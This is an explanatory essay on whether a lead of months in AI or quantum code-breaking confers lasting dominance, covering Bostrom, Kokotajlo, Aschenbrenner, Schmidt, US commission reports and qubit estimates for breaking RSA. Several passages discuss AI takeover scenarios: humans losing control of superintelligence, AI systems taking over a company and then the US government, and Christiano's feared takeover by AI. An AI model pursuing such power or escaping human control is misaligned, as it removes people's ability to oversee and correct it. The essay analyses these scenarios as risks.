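# Is a short lead in AI or quantum technology enough to dominate?

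## What a technological lead is, and where the claim about short leads came from

A technological lead is the advantage a country, company or laboratory has when it can do something with a technology that its rivals cannot yet do, or cannot do as well. In most industries, a lead of a few months brings some extra sales and then disappears. For artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing, however, some governments, companies and writers claim that whoever is ahead by a few months or a year could stay ahead for good and turn that position into economic or military dominance.

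The two technologies have little in common apart from the claim about short leads. In this debate, AI mostly means large models that learn from data and can write software, answer questions and carry out research tasks. These models are general tools that improve gradually and can help build their own successors. Quantum computers are specialised machines that use the behaviour of matter at very small scales to perform certain calculations that would take ordinary computers impossibly long. The use that most concerns governments is breaking the public-key encryption that protects most communication on the internet.

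The strongest AI models of December 2026 come from American companies, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that cheaper Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, perform nearly as well. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, reported in *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (2025) that the United States leads most quantum research, while China has industrial-scale funding and central coordination.

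### Three ways of being ahead

A time lead is how long the follower takes to match a capability after the leader reaches it. A capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's on the same date. Both usually refer to the frontier, the most capable systems that exist at a given time, released or not. A lead in use depends instead on how far factories, armies and firms have put the technology to work, and a country can have one without owning the best systems.

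The size of a capability gap depends on both the time lead and how fast capability grows. Suppose a follower is always exactly six months behind, and that capability can be expressed as a single number (a generous assumption) that doubles at a steady pace. The leader's systems are then better by a factor of 2^(L/D), where L is the time lead, here six months, and D is the doubling time.

| Time in which capability doubles | Leader's capability relative to a follower six months behind |
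|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

If capability doubles every two years, a six-month lead leaves the two sides nearly equal, and a bigger budget or better-trained staff could cancel the difference. If the doubling time then drops to one month, the leader's advantage grows from 1.2 times to 64 times within half a year, and the two sides are hardly comparable, even though the follower is still six months behind. Much of the dispute about short leads in AI is about whether such a speed-up will happen. Whatever the ratio is now, the follower will have today's leading capability in six months, so the leader gains something decisive only if it can act before then.

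Code-breaking does not fit this pattern well. A quantum computer that falls slightly short of the size or accuracy needed to break an encryption method cannot break it at all. The leader's advantage in this task therefore begins when its machine crosses that threshold and mostly ends when the follower's does.

A country that leads at the frontier can still trail in how widely its models are used. The House Homeland Security Committee found that firms in the United States, which has the best models, already use Chinese open-weight models widely, although much of that use is hard to track. Chinese developers are also not all focused on the frontier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's policy priorities.

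The general word for these movements is diffusion, the spread of a technology to other makers and into use across an economy or military. Diffusion to rival makers shortens a lead, but a leader also relies on diffusion into its own factories and armed forces to benefit from that lead.

Analysts often use compute, the computing power that developers need to train, run and experiment with AI models, as a stand-in for all of this because they can count chips. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds project that the United States will have seven times the compute available to Chinese firms in 2027 under a lenient export policy, and twelve times under strict enforcement. But compute is an input, so having twelve times as much does not mean that a country's models are twelve times as good or that it leads by any particular number of months.

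The value of a lead also depends on the contest. In a winner-take-all contest, the first or best competitor gets nearly all the gains. A patent race is close to this because the second inventor may get nothing. In the car market, by contrast, even the tenth-best manufacturer sells cars. People who claim that a short lead is enough to dominate are in effect saying that AI, or code-breaking, is close to winner-take-all, like a patent race.

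### Good's machine and Bostrom's race

The reason for treating AI as an exception goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good (1962) imagined researchers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at much greater expense, one with that of a human baby. They would educate the second machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage.

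Three years later, Good (1965) published the version that later writers quote, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

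Recursive self-improvement now refers to a process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is the very fast, accelerating growth in capability that this process might cause. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because AI systems can keep improving their successors while progress slows down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Goujon and Reynolds, for Rhodium Group, treat recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. Laboratories have used AI for years to write code and optimise chip operations. They judge that "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention, is not yet possible but may be near.

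Good's argument does not depend on a rival builder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added competition between projects in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. Such a project would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a level of technological and other advantages large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The holder might not use that advantage to dominate. If it did, the result could be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the global level strong enough to solve all major coordination problems.

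This standard is much higher than ordinary military superiority. Mateusz, in work for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was stronger by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but still failed to get the political outcome it wanted.

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, explains how Bostrom got from a short lead to such a large advantage. In some historical cases, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether a lead of that size matters depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because a faster takeoff widens the gap between projects. Even if the second project begins its takeoff before the first has finished, it may still be far inferior when the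 first reaches superintelligence, because the steepest growth comes last. Bostrom also listed conditions that could widen or narrow the gap, including how easily ideas spread, whether a government regulates the leader or seizes its winnings, and how easy it is to stay ahead once far enough ahead.

Grace published an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano alongside the summary. Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or wartime coalition, because a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than everyone else together. He also argued that the inventor usually does best by selling the tool, and that a team with a $1 billion budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely, and added in the discussion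 that even this would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise.

The figure of 10,000 fits a company, but the increase needed depends on who is ahead. A country that already produces a quarter of world output needs only a threefold increase to match everyone else combined, although tripling a whole economy's output is a different task from speeding up a laboratory. Grace similarly argued that the United States, a large part of the world, might plausibly have used the first atomic bombs to dominate, but that a small group could hardly have done so. Policy discussions later applied the argument to states instead of Bostrom's projects, which made Christiano's arithmetic less forceful.

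### From philosophy to Washington

That move happened mostly in 2024. American politicians and executives had talked of an "AI race" for years, but, as Mateusz notes, they seldom made clear whether they meant world domination or ordinary economic competition. Two essays that year removed much of the ambiguity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* of a coalition of democracies using AI to gain "robust military superiority". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, went further in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argued that a country's other strengths can make up for falling behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, but not for falling behind in superintelligence.

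Aschenbrenner also gave a length for the lead, writing that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Shorter versions of the claim tend to omit this important condition. Mateusz treats Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's concept. That seems unjustified, at least for Amodei's, because a coalition can have robust military superiority and still be far from able to dominate the world.

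The idea appeared in official advice to Congress in November 2024. Congress had created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners voted to approve, had as its top recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners proposed giving the government broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also proposed a "DX Rating" for items in the AI supply chain, which is the highest priority in the defence procurement system and obliges suppliers to fill the rated orders first.

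The commissioners defined AGI as systems as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different thresholds, and the recommendation doesn't specify which one the country should race to reach. Good's process might begin when AI matches people, and would already be close to its end point by the time AI surpasses the best of them at everything. The text of the recommendation also doesn't use recursive self-improvement to justify the race. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, instead argued from history that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, which is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's.

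In *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence "threadbare". According to Mateusz, Lovely objected partly because the commissioners cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to build AGI for a decisive advantage.

A year later the Commission extended the claim to a second technology. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) states that "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" will gain, among other things, a "likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting". It groups the two technologies together, although a lead in quantum would have to become persistent in quite a different way from a lead in AI.

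By November 2026 the Commission's attention had shifted towards supply and use. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the Commission's AI recommendations include security evaluations of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive settings and tighter conditions on advanced chip exports. But the language of a single decisive race has persisted. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

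### Where the positions part

Amadori and colleagues call the strong view the dominance doctrine and describe it as a series of steps. AI takes over AI research, rivals can no longer catch up with the leader, the leader uses its advantage to build superior weapons and industry, and it can then easily neutralise its opponents. They contrast this with an extinction doctrine, in which people lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it, and a replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over many human tasks without giving any one actor the means to prevail over all others. People who reject the dominance doctrine dispute different steps, and they differ on four questions.

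For Goujon and Reynolds at Rhodium Group, the fundamental issue is whether full recursive self-improvement would widen the gap into a decisive lead for the frontrunner or have effects that play out gradually. They place Anthropic and many advocates of strict technology controls on one side. The other side includes Jensen Huang, who resigned from the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, and others who regard self-improvement as one more step in normal AI development.

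The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A follower that relies on copying will stay close to the leader but may struggle to pass it, and it depends on access that the leader can try to cut off.

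A large lead can still be temporary. It lasts only if something keeps followers from closing the gap, such as self-reinforcing economic growth or the leader's use of force to stop rival programmes.

Whether a technological lead brings dominance depends partly on whether its holder can use it. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. They report that the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an opponent with superintelligence.

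A lead allows its holder to dominate only if the holder can turn it into power over others while it lasts. This may be possible even with a lead that followers will copy within a year, and it isn't guaranteed by a permanent one. Mateusz adds that a country could in principle obtain a decisive strategic advantage and still be wrong to race for it, because its rivals would see the attempt and respond.

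## The case that a lead of months in AI can decide the outcome

Three people have argued most influentially that a few months could settle the contest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worked the argument out in most detail in 2019. Leopold Aschenbrenner turned it into a case for American policy in 2024. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told audiences in 2025 why a follower six months behind might never catch up. Put together, their versions come to four premises:

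1. AI speeds up AI research. Once AI systems can do the work of a laboratory's researchers, the laboratory can run as many of them as its compute and electricity allow.
2. Faster progress turns a fixed time lead into a larger capability gap.
3. The leader can keep its advances private for as long as the lead matters.
4. A large enough capability gap gives its holder the ability to dominate everyone else.

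AI already speeds up AI research at the frontier, as Patel (2026) points out in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, although how far this will go is a separate question. Kokotajlo's essay mostly concerns the other three premises. It deserves a close reading because he later found a serious mistake in it.

### Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project or AI could become able to dominate the world even in a "soft takeoff", in which AI transforms the world through continuous growth spread over many competing projects. He put the chance of this at 30% or more. He accepted Paul Christiano's slogan that a soft takeoff would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. But he disagreed with people who concluded that no single project could get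 a decisive strategic advantage, since its rivals would always be only slightly weaker and could join forces against it.

Kokotajlo compared military strength across time with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, so if the whole country had appeared in 1910, it would probably have beaten everyone else combined. He rated the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world, which gives them roughly a 15% chance of winning.

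Kokotajlo gave several reasons for concluding that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. A fighter plane could keep shooting down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. Any of the great powers of 1910 could have conquered all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way. He thought no country had taken over the world because several always stayed near the front and kept one another in check.

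Kokotajlo, who said he was no historian, was arguing by analogy, and the analogy has gaps. Better ships and planes win battles, but conquering the world also takes supplies. An army from 1939 would need fuel, steel and spare parts in quantities that the industry of 1910 might not have been able to produce. The analogy also assumes that a great power has the lead, and a company with the same 30-year lead would start with far less than a great power would.

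### Shrinking 30 years to a few months

If a 30-year lead was decisive at the pace of the industrial era, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster. At 100 times the old pace, a lead of a little under four months should be enough. Leads of this size are fairly common among technology projects, so the argument seemed worrying even to someone who expected a gradual takeoff.

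Kokotajlo illustrated this with a story in which the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the transition. They take huge investments or become state projects, and they stop sharing their discoveries while still reading everything that others publish. The best company is a year ahead. Spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months halfway through the transition, but by then, he wrote, six months equals 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, and the leader has a reasonable chance of being able to take over the world.

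By his own assumption that progress will be 10 to 100 times faster than in the industrial era, a six-month lead equals 5 to 50 years at the old pace, not 15 to 150. The larger range would require progress to be 30 to 300 times faster. A six-month lead reaches the 30 years he treats as decisive only when progress is about 60 times faster, so it passes his test in the upper part of his range and fails in the lower part. At 10 times the old pace, the leader in the story has the equivalent of a five-year lead, which no great power has ever used to conquer the others.

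### How one project could stay ahead of a larger world

Kokotajlo built a toy model to show that a project can pull ahead of everyone without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which critics of the idea often said was necessary. Each project in the model discovers innovations at its own rate and decides whether to publish or hoard each one. It can use all public innovations plus its own hoard, so the project with the biggest hoard has the most innovations to use, however many the others discover between them.

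Suppose, for example, that the rest of the world publishes 1,000 innovations a year, the leading project hoards 50 a year, and the runner-up hoards 40. After five years both projects can use the same 5,000 public innovations, but the leader has 250 of its own and the runner-up has 200. The leader is ahead of everyone, and its margin over the runner-up keeps growing, even though the rest of the world discovers 20 times as many innovations as the leader does. Kokotajlo added that in reality a project's rate of discovery should rise with the number of innovations it can use, which would make the margin grow faster.

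The model has some basis in fact. In the spring of 2025, Schmidt said that American developers had immediately adopted efficiency improvements from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models, according to the transcript in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*. American laboratories keep many of their methods secret, so they can draw on Chinese discoveries more easily than Chinese laboratories can draw on American ones.

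### Leaks, sales and coalitions

A hoard of innovations only helps its owner if it stays private. Kokotajlo considered three ways an innovation could get out: an insider leaks it, a spy steals it, or the owner sells it or uses it in a way others can copy.

He argued that leaks and spying would not speed up along with the technology, because people and institutions would still work at roughly their present pace. A three-year secret project would then suffer about as many leaks as one does today, even if it made 30 years' worth of progress. His example was the Manhattan Project, where the Soviet Union had spies but still needed four more years to build a bomb. The example is weaker for AI, because stolen bomb designs were of little use until Soviet engineers had built reactors and produced plutonium, while a stolen AI model runs on any suitable computers.

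Kokotajlo also raised a case that fits his argument less well. As he recalled it, England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints out anyway. He answered that a whole economy is much leakier than one AI project, and that England would have had to keep its secrets for 30 years instead of three.

The pressure to sell is harder to dismiss. A company that keeps its best technology to itself gives up income, and competitors that sell theirs can use the money to overtake it. Kokotajlo replied that investors and parent companies already tolerate years of losses. He pointed to DeepMind, which was then costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year, and thought a leading project could survive on such support for about five years.

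The sums have since grown much larger. In a March 2026 talk, Schmidt estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs around $50 billion (The Singju Post, 2026). Few investors could fund that for five years without revenue. A government could, and Kokotajlo allowed that one might step in. A company can also sell access to a model without revealing how it built it, although customers may then train their own models on the stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation.

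Followers could also form a coalition, pool their discoveries and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo because AI research depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive strategic advantage. Neither reply is very strong. If AI systems take over AI research, it will depend less on exceptional people and more on compute, which allies can pool. And if a coalition that started behind can overtake the leader, the leader's short lead was not decisive.

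### The mistake Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). Commenters had attacked the claim that a project could hold its lead for several years, but he thought none of them had found the real problem, which was that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time.

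In the invented example above, the leader is 50 innovations ahead, and its margin grows every year. But the runner-up gains access to 1,040 innovations a year, so it will reach the leader's current total in less than three weeks.

General acceleration makes the problem worse. Suppose that at the old pace a follower gains access to 100 new ideas a year, and that the leader has hoarded 300 more ideas than the follower. The table shows what happens as everyone speeds up, assuming, as Kokotajlo does, that the leader needs the equivalent of 30 years at the old pace.

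| Pace of progress | New ideas a year for the follower | Time lead that 300 ideas provide | Time lead needed to dominate | Ideas needed for that lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 100 | 3 years | 30 years | 3,000 |
| 10 times faster | 1,000 | 0.3 years | 3 years | 3,000 |
| 100 times faster | 10,000 | 11 days | 0.3 years | 3,000 |

A faster pace shortens both the lead the project needs and the lead it has by the same factor. In every row of the table, the leader needs ten times as many hoarded ideas as it has. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

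This holds when the acceleration reaches everyone at once, but not when each project speeds itself up using its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compared the second case to two identical cars accelerating one after the other up a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top.

If each project's stock of ideas grows at a rate proportional to its size, a project with A ideas discovers kA new ones a year. The follower then reaches the leader's present stock after ln(A₁/A₂)/k years, where A₁ is the leader's stock and A₂ the follower's. Both stocks grow by the same proportion, so their ratio and the time lead stay constant while the difference in ideas keeps growing. In this model the original argument works, and a three-year lead that survives a tenfold acceleration equals 30 years of progress at the old pace.

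Real projects are somewhere in between. Kokotajlo wrote that if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, most of the acceleration helps the leader and its rival equally. The leader then gets slightly further ahead in progress, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. So the leader must both keep its own work secret and produce a large share of all the progress that matters. Kokotajlo guessed that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough, but he did not derive that number.

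He still defended the essay's claims that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common and that such a lead would probably be decisive if a project could hold it throughout a soft takeoff. In the discussion below the review, he said that the corrected argument supports "something close to the opposite conclusion" when progress is spread over many projects. Even so, he thought a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of acceleration, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as the technology.

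The exchange also narrowed Kokotajlo's disagreement with Christiano, who accepted that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Christiano's doubts were about companies. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism, with the help of advanced technology, rather than fighting it. He usually assumed that AI systems would already have taken over the company.

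### Aschenbrenner's estimates: years, or "mere months"

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* gave more than one figure for a decisive lead. His main estimate was one to three years, which he illustrated with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defences. A US-led coalition whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. By his count, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

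He then supposed that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. This is the same kind of scaling as Kokotajlo's, at the slow end of the range. At 10 times the historical pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20- or 30-year lead the coalition had in the Gulf War. A one-year lead would reach that level only if progress were at least 20 times the historical pace. At 10 times the pace, a six-month lead would amount to only five years.

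His claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive therefore depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI goes from roughly matching people to substantially surpassing them in a few months. He suggested that owning the first superintelligent systems might be enough even before anyone had deployed them widely, for example because they could hack and shut down an opponent's forces. He called this plausible rather than likely. The leader would also have only those few months to act.

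The least developed part of this argument is how a better model defeats an army. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Dario Amodei's essays on pacing (slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up). Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances seem to stop mattering.

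Aschenbrenner was also much less confident than Kokotajlo that the leader could keep its advances private. He expected that within a few years the West's advantage in algorithms could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he considered the laboratories' security so weak that China could easily steal the key ideas. He rejected the objection that stolen ideas are useless without practical experience, because Chinese developers already knew how to train large models and someone could pass on the missing recipe in an hour's phone call. If China stole a finished automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps a faster one if it took fewer precautions. So in his version of the argument, a lead of months could be decisive if the laboratories first improve their security drastically.

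Aschenbrenner also thought that barely winning would probably be a pyrrhic victory, because a lead of months can be long enough to win but too short to win safely. A country two months ahead cannot slow down for safety without losing its lead. With a two-year lead, it could spend six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion making sure its systems were under control.

### Schmidt's argument about slopes

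In the same 2025 talk, given at a TED conference, Schmidt asked the interviewer to imagine being six months ahead of him on the path to superintelligence. Being six months behind sounds "pretty good", he said, but AI companies are network-effect businesses, in which "it is the slope of your improvement that determines everything". In his example, a company with 1,000 programmers creates a million AI programmers, which need only electricity and never quit. Its progress speeds up, then speeds up further as it nears superintelligence. At that point, Schmidt said, "I will not be able to catch you", according to Coconote's record of the talk.

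Steep progress alone does not make a lead of months decisive. In Schmidt's account, both sides follow the same path, so the follower's progress should also become steep six months later. If progress eventually levels off, the follower reaches the same level as the leader.

The follower will eventually catch up unless something slows it down or speeds up only the leader. Network effects can do this, because a product with many users attracts more users, whose data and money can help improve it further. But Schmidt's million AI programmers are not a network effect, because a follower with enough compute can create its own. The leader could also stop the follower by force or sabotage, but then it would win because of what it did during the six months, and the steepness of the curve would only determine how much it could do in that time.

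The follower in the story understands this, so it tries to steal the leader's code, then to plant spies, then to tamper with the leader's model. When these attempts fail, it considers bombing the leader's data centre. Schmidt said that people were already seriously discussing such pre-emptive attacks, and thought the problem was probably five years away. He repeated the scenario at a Washington exhibition in June, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025). If rivals believe his argument, they may disrupt the leader's work before its six months are up.

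Even so, Schmidt warned against a US crash programme. In March 2025 he said, with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, that treating the contest like the Manhattan Project could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*).

### How their views have changed

By the end of 2025 Schmidt no longer wrote as though one race would settle everything. In *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, Schmidt (2025) described several overlapping contests, including one over putting AI to use and one between open and closed models. He warned of "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era", citing a poll in which 60% of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, compared with 37% of American workers.

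In March 2026 Schmidt repeated the story of 1,000 researchers and a million AI agents, but this time he presented it as a belief held by people in San Francisco, who expected superintelligence within two to three years. The Singju Post quotes him as saying that recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet", although laboratories had shown it in limited demonstrations. When the host asked whether any company would pull ahead, he guessed that there was room for at least ten companies at the frontier, and admitted that he was making the number up. He still believed that the fastest learner would win.

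That October he estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, down from one to two years not long before. China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026) reports that he also predicted most countries would use Chinese models and said the competition was not zero-sum. In his 2025 story, the same six-month gap left the follower hopelessly behind. That story and his October remarks are compatible if the steep part of the curve has not begun.

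Kokotajlo's concern has shifted from which project wins to whether people remain in charge. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of their best few AI systems, so about ten artificial minds decide almost everything. Nobody can yet reliably choose the values of those minds. He also said that security experts at major AI laboratories tell him China has probably already penetrated the laboratories. If the experts are right, the leaders' advances are much less private than his 2019 argument required.

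His group now wants governments to give up secrecy. Its policy plan, *AI 2040*, recommends delaying superintelligence. According to Lawfare, the United States and China would make their AI research highly transparent to each other under the plan to prevent a race. This would remove the hoarding that his toy model depended on.

Christiano, the supporter of soft takeoff whose slogan Kokotajlo borrowed, has also changed his view. He now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Progress that fast would make a lead of months more valuable by Kokotajlo's original reasoning, but in the takeover Christiano fears, control goes to the AI systems rather than to the company or country that was ahead.

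## The case that the first code-breaking quantum computer gives lasting superiority

Unlike the argument about AI, which depends on progress getting faster, the argument about quantum computing depends on reaching a threshold, the ability to break today's public-key encryption. The owner of the first machine to reach it could read secrets that everyone else still believes are safe.

The boldest official version of the claim is in the staff paper that USCC published in November 2025. Its author, the policy analyst Joseph Federici, wrote that whoever gets there first "could lock in irreversible strategic superiority". The commissioners' recommendation, which the paper reprints, is more careful and warns only of "irreversible strategic consequences". If a rival learns the names of a country's spies, the damage is irreversible even if the rival's advantage ends a year later. But superiority would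 be irreversible only if it lasted after a second machine arrived and encryption changed worldwide.

The commissioners recommend that Congress set a national goal, called "Quantum First", of reaching a quantum advantage in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science by 2030. They also propose funding hardware, laboratories, training and a new software institute. Their working assumption is that China is racing to build a code-breaking machine and is probably hiding its best work. Outsiders can't easily check this because China keeps most of its quantum research secret.

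Federici has since made a milder case. *Before Q-Day* (Kop and Federici, 2026) argues that the country that best uses the time before a code-breaking quantum computer arrives will hold "the advantage for decades". On this view, preparation matters at least as much as being first.

### How the machine would break encryption

Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met exchange secrets. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key that unlocks it. In RSA, one of the most common systems, the public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor N can work out the private key. In RSA-2048, N has 617 digits, and no published method lets an ordinary computer factor it in a reasonable time. Elliptic-curve encryption, the main alternative, relies on a different mathematical problem and gets similar protection from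 shorter keys.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that solves both problems. For factoring, it works like this:

1. Choose a number g, calculate its successive powers, and keep only the remainder after dividing each by N. The remainders eventually repeat after r steps.
2. Use the quantum computer to find r. It processes a great many powers at once, then uses interference between the possible answers to cancel the wrong ones and strengthen the right one.
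3. On an ordinary computer, find the largest number that divides both N and g^(r/2) − 1, then do the same with g^(r/2) + 1. These are usually factors of N. If they aren't, start again with another g.

For example, if N = 15 and g = 2, dividing the successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1 and then 2 again. The sequence repeats every four terms, so r is 4 and g^(r/2) is 4. Subtracting 1 from that 4 gives 3 and adding 1 gives 5, which are the factors of 15. With a 617-digit number, the sequence is far too long for an ordinary computer to list, so the second step needs a quantum computer.

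The owner of such a machine could decrypt messages, including old ones. An intelligence service can copy encrypted traffic today and store it until it can decrypt it, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". According to the staff paper, China already does this. The owner could also forge digital signatures, which computers use to check that a software update or a payment is genuine.

The owner would probably keep the machine secret, because others would hurry to change their encryption if they learned of it. Britain hid for almost 30 years that it had read Germany's Enigma messages during the war. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) expect quantum research to become less open as such machines get closer. They think the world could conceivably first learn of one from unexplained cryptocurrency transactions.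 But secrecy limits what the owner can do, since acting on too many stolen secrets would reveal the machine.

### How big a machine it would take

Physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make errors constantly, so engineers combine hundreds of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. A calculation that needs fewer than 2,000 logical qubits can therefore require a million physical ones.

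The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA encryption has fallen quickly. It was about a billion in 2010, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, put it at 20 million. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, reduced it to under a million. The 2019 and 2025 estimates assume the same hardware, a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours and one operation in a thousand goes wrong. The twentyfold reduction came mainly from more efficient arithmetic, denser storage of idle qubits and a more efficient way of preparing the special quantum states that the calculation consumes.

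The 2026 estimates are lower because they assume different machines. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, allow qubits to connect over longer distances. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use single atoms as qubits, which lasers can move next to one another. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, use circuits that make one of the two main kinds of error very rare.

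| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time to break one key |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | about 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | about 23,000 | 3 days |

Only the first two rows of the table are directly comparable. Gidney wrote that he saw no way to reach 100,000 qubits under his assumptions. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), the newest work under those assumptions, still needs a million qubits but cuts the running time to 2.66 days. Babbush and colleagues doubt that the Pinnacle design would be easier to build than a larger, simpler machine, because each qubit needs ten connections and nobody has a way to process the error signals fast enough. The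 lowest figure in the table requires qubits that go about 100 years without one type of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If they go only an hour without that error, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits.

Existing machines are still far too small. Cain and colleagues report that researchers have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array, but have performed error-corrected computation on no more than about 500.

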